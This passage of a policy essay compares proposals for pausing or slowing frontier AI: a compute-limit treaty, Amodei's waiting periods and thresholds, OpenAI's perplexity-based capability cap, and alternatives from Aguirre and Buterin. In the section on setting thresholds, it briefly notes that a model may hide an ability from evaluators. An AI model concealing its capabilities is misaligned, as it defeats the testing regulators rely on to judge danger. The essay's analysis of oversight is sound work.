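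An American ban would not stop companies in China, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest one might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may not welcome any AI law they pass.

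### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows in detail what an international halt would involve. The treaty would limit how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
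| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would prefer their treaty to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose to limit computation because inspectors can measure it, and set the limit low because nobody knows how much is dangerous. The treaty would forbid companies to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its technical staff could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

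A limit on computation would not be enough if training methods kept improving. Each year, researchers have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. So the treaty would also forbid research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it here.

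To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to sites that inspectors could visit. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers between them.

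At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A government that hid 260 of them could finish in three months, and inspectors might never notice. But a training run a thousand times larger would need 260,000 chips to finish in the same time, and those would be far harder to hide. The low limit therefore leaves a margin for undetected cheating, as long as training methods don't improve much.

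Under the inspection rules, a country that suspects a secret project in another can request a challenge inspection, but every member of the executive council must consent. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but those go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against them. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, though, and both governments would still have satellites, spies and informants.

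If a country broke the treaty, the others could impose sanctions and then disrupt its work in other ways. Keeping the chips at known sites would make them easier to disable, but a government that openly abandoned the treaty would still have them and could move quickly. Scher and colleagues say that decommissioning the chips and the industry that makes them might add a decade or more of warning. They decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI. They are optimistic that good inspections and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt it.

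#### State power and the leading companies

A government that can track chips, interview scientists and imprison people for forbidden research could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that the current course is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might command the most powerful technology in the world. They also propose limiting each government's new powers to narrow purposes, making their use more transparent and sharing control between countries.

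Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is fifty years away, or impossible with present methods, governments would have these powers for decades without preventing any comparable tyranny. International control would also do little to protect a Chinese researcher whose government used the treaty as an excuse to watch her.

The treaty could also entrench the leading AI companies. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. The owners could keep using these models, but a newcomer could not lawfully train a rival on the same scale. Scher and colleagues do not address this in their replies to objections. One possible remedy is to require the owners to license their models to competitors at a regulated price.

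#### Stored-up progress

Bostrom warned that AI might advance explosively once a pause ended. If training methods kept improving at the recent rate of about threefold a year during a five-year halt, each chip could do about 240 times as much training by the end (3⁵ = 243). Stopping research on those methods too would prevent this part of the jump.

However, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would track new chips but let factories keep making them, so chips would continue to pile up. If the treaty then collapsed, the world could have far more computing power than when the treaty began. They rely on enforcement to prevent a collapse and have no separate plan for one. Limiting chip production would reduce the danger but make today's AI more expensive to use.

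#### Ending the halt, and its costs

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the limits open to negotiation. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and that there should be consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Development would then resume in a single project under international monitoring. These suggestions resemble one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, but they do not include asking the public. Because the executive council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block the lifting of the limits on its own, and the people of other countries would have no vote.

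Some people think AI could do the alignment research itself, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

They also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They don't think governments are ready for the full treaty, so they propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then adding the more burdensome limits as political support grows.

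The plan depends heavily on premise (4), that holding back is possible. It depends less on premise (5), because no country would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to slow frontier AI without stopping it. The fullest account of the five principles in his November essay is in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026):

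- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. A regulator could block a release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees.
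- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The regulator could make the wait considerably longer, and some safety work would be exempt.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability unless their safeguards had kept up. A regulator would set the levels. (Amodei also considers limiting the computing power that companies spend on raising capability, but prefers this option.)

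The wait is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from running out of control. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first takes six months to build. While a model is waiting, the company continues with its older ones. On these invented assumptions, the first five models would be ready after the following numbers of months:

| Wait | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
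| None | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| 14 days | 6 | 9.2 | 11 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 90 days | 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15 | 16.5 |

Without a wait, the gaps between models shrink so fast that, in theory, any number of models could arrive within a year. A 90-day wait gives people about five more months before the fifth model, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself adds less than one. But progress keeps accelerating even with the longer wait. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that the waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

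The regulator could answer Yoon by extending the wait. But if the rule covers only models much stronger than their predecessors, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly stronger ones. The regulator could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

#### Whether anyone can set the thresholds

The fifth principle could be nearly as strict as the restraint argument. If the regulator decided that no existing safeguards were adequate for superintelligence, nobody could lawfully build it. This would place the burden of proof on developers, as premise (2) requires. But the principle would permit superintelligence as soon as the regulator was satisfied, whether or not the public agreed.

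It also depends on the regulator being able to judge danger. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project say neither scientists nor regulators can reliably do so. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Regulators could catch some dangers early by testing models at intervals during training, but a model may hide an ability or show it only when someone gives it better tools. Scher and colleagues' crude limit on computation avoids this problem by stopping people well before anyone would need to judge whether a model is dangerous.

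Zvi Mowshowitz worries on his blog, thezvi, that companies could also game the risk assessments. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate policy that it actually follows. He still supports the assessments, but wants someone to explain how the government would enforce them.

#### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting any AI company design the rules. He was responding to Amodei's first essay, from September, and thinks all of its proposals would benefit Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

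Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the companies did, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking, as Arthur Andersen depended on Enron while auditing its accounts. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many would soon apply for engineering jobs at the same companies.

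Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection. He now wants a law to require the evaluators, and says nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they have followed the new law. He hasn't said who would pay the evaluators. The government could pay them with a fee on the industry, which would at least stop a company from choosing and paying its own evaluators.

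The charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, is harder to dismiss. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with much of the essay, but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. After the draft leaked, a senior Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, according to UA.News.

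UA.News also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. His point is less reassuring because the October draft became public through a leak. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

#### China

A US law wouldn't impose the same limits on Chinese companies. To hold them back, Amodei would block sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and stop Chinese users from renting American data centres remotely, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This could give American companies time to take more care, but it wouldn't limit what Chinese developers may build with the chips they already have.

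A slower pace may store up less progress than a halt, because companies continue to train and learn from new models, but it can still store up some. In the notes to his essay, Amodei says smaller-scale research has continued during Anthropic's six-week delay and will recover part of the lost time.

### OpenAI's capability limit

Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's. OpenAI suggests two principles for industry standards. The first is a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. This limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards each time they pass a capability threshold.

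Altman and Brockman's limit is stricter in one respect than Amodei's plan or the treaty. Both of those would eventually let people build as powerful a system as they liked if they could show it was safe. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even on a perfectly aligned system, in case people could not control it.

They propose monitorability as the test at the first threshold, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. This test could be demanding if monitoring becomes harder as models improve, as OpenAI has found. A developer that could no longer monitor its models would have to stop until it found a solution.

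#### Measuring ability by perplexity

To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next word a probability pᵢ at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

and a lower number is better. Suppose a model gives the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, so they could see a model approaching a threshold before they finished it.

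Laboratories calculate perplexity per piece of a word, and models can split the same text into different numbers of pieces. If one model splits two words into two pieces, another splits them into four, and both give the whole text a probability of 1/16, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2. The second looks better even though it predicted the text no better. Regulators could fix this by choosing a standard text and scoring models per letter.

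Perplexity also doesn't reflect much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make a model much more capable without bringing it closer to a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code.

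Perplexity also doesn't show how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though those models could not do most people's jobs. A limit on how much smarter than people AI may become would need a measure on which human ability is a meaningful reference point, such as how well people can check the AI's work.

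#### What OpenAI leaves open

Altman and Brockman leave the size of the limit to society, which is close to the consent in premise (2), but they don't say how society would decide. They also name no one to check the thresholds and no penalty for ignoring them. In 2023, OpenAI at least proposed an international inspectorate.

Altman and Brockman hope common standards would protect careful companies from losing business to careless ones. This would work only if the careless companies complied, and the two do not say how to deal with a company or country that cheats.

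Capability caps deal better with stored-up progress. A company might accumulate chips and better methods while it waited at one threshold, but it would have to stop again at the next. The thresholds could also help newcomers, because the leaders would have to wait while others caught up. OpenAI said in 2023 that developers below a high threshold should not need licences or audits, which would spare small companies the expense.

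### Building something else

Some advocates of restraint also propose what developers should build instead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI becomes most dangerous when one system combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would let developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of these, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but does little else.

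Aguirre would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and limit how fast models could run. Governments would track large amounts of computing power, and the limits would stay until countries agreed to raise them. His training limit is a thousand times higher than the treaty's, so it would disrupt the industry much less, but about six years of progress at the recent rate would make up the difference. He would make developers of systems with all three features pay for any harm they caused, even if they had been careful, whereas Amodei would hold companies liable only for carelessness. Stricter liability should discourage ordinary accidents, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

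The plan depends on premise (1) and on the hope that tools can provide most of the benefits people want from superintelligence. The main difficulty is that customers will pay for autonomy. A company that sells a tool for planning experiments will be tempted to let it run them too, and if the company won't, an outside programmer may. Aguirre's limits and liability rules would discourage this but could not stop every programmer.

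Aguirre thinks nobody could control superintelligence, so the first country to build it would lose power along with everyone else. If governments believed him, each would have a selfish reason to stop. But a government that expected to keep control would still be tempted to cheat.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks for even less restriction. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include vaccines, air filters that remove germs, and more secure software. He would forbid nothing at first, so this part of his plan needs no inspectors, gives cheaters nothing to exploit, and doesn't depend on premise (4).

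Scher and colleagues support such work but think it would be inadequate. Some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence, and they suggest biological weapons may be one example. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers might have an advantage for years while people repaired their systems. Better security would also not help much against a superintelligence that invented a new kind of weapon.

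Buterin proposed a stronger measure in January 2025, in case liability rules proved insufficient. Large AI chips would need electronic permission every week from three international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could withhold permission and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The permission would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use it to shut down a single company or country. This is a better safeguard against favouritism than the treaty has, though the bodies would have enormous power over the economy. The pause would not prevent a jump afterwards, because all the idle chips could restart in the same week.
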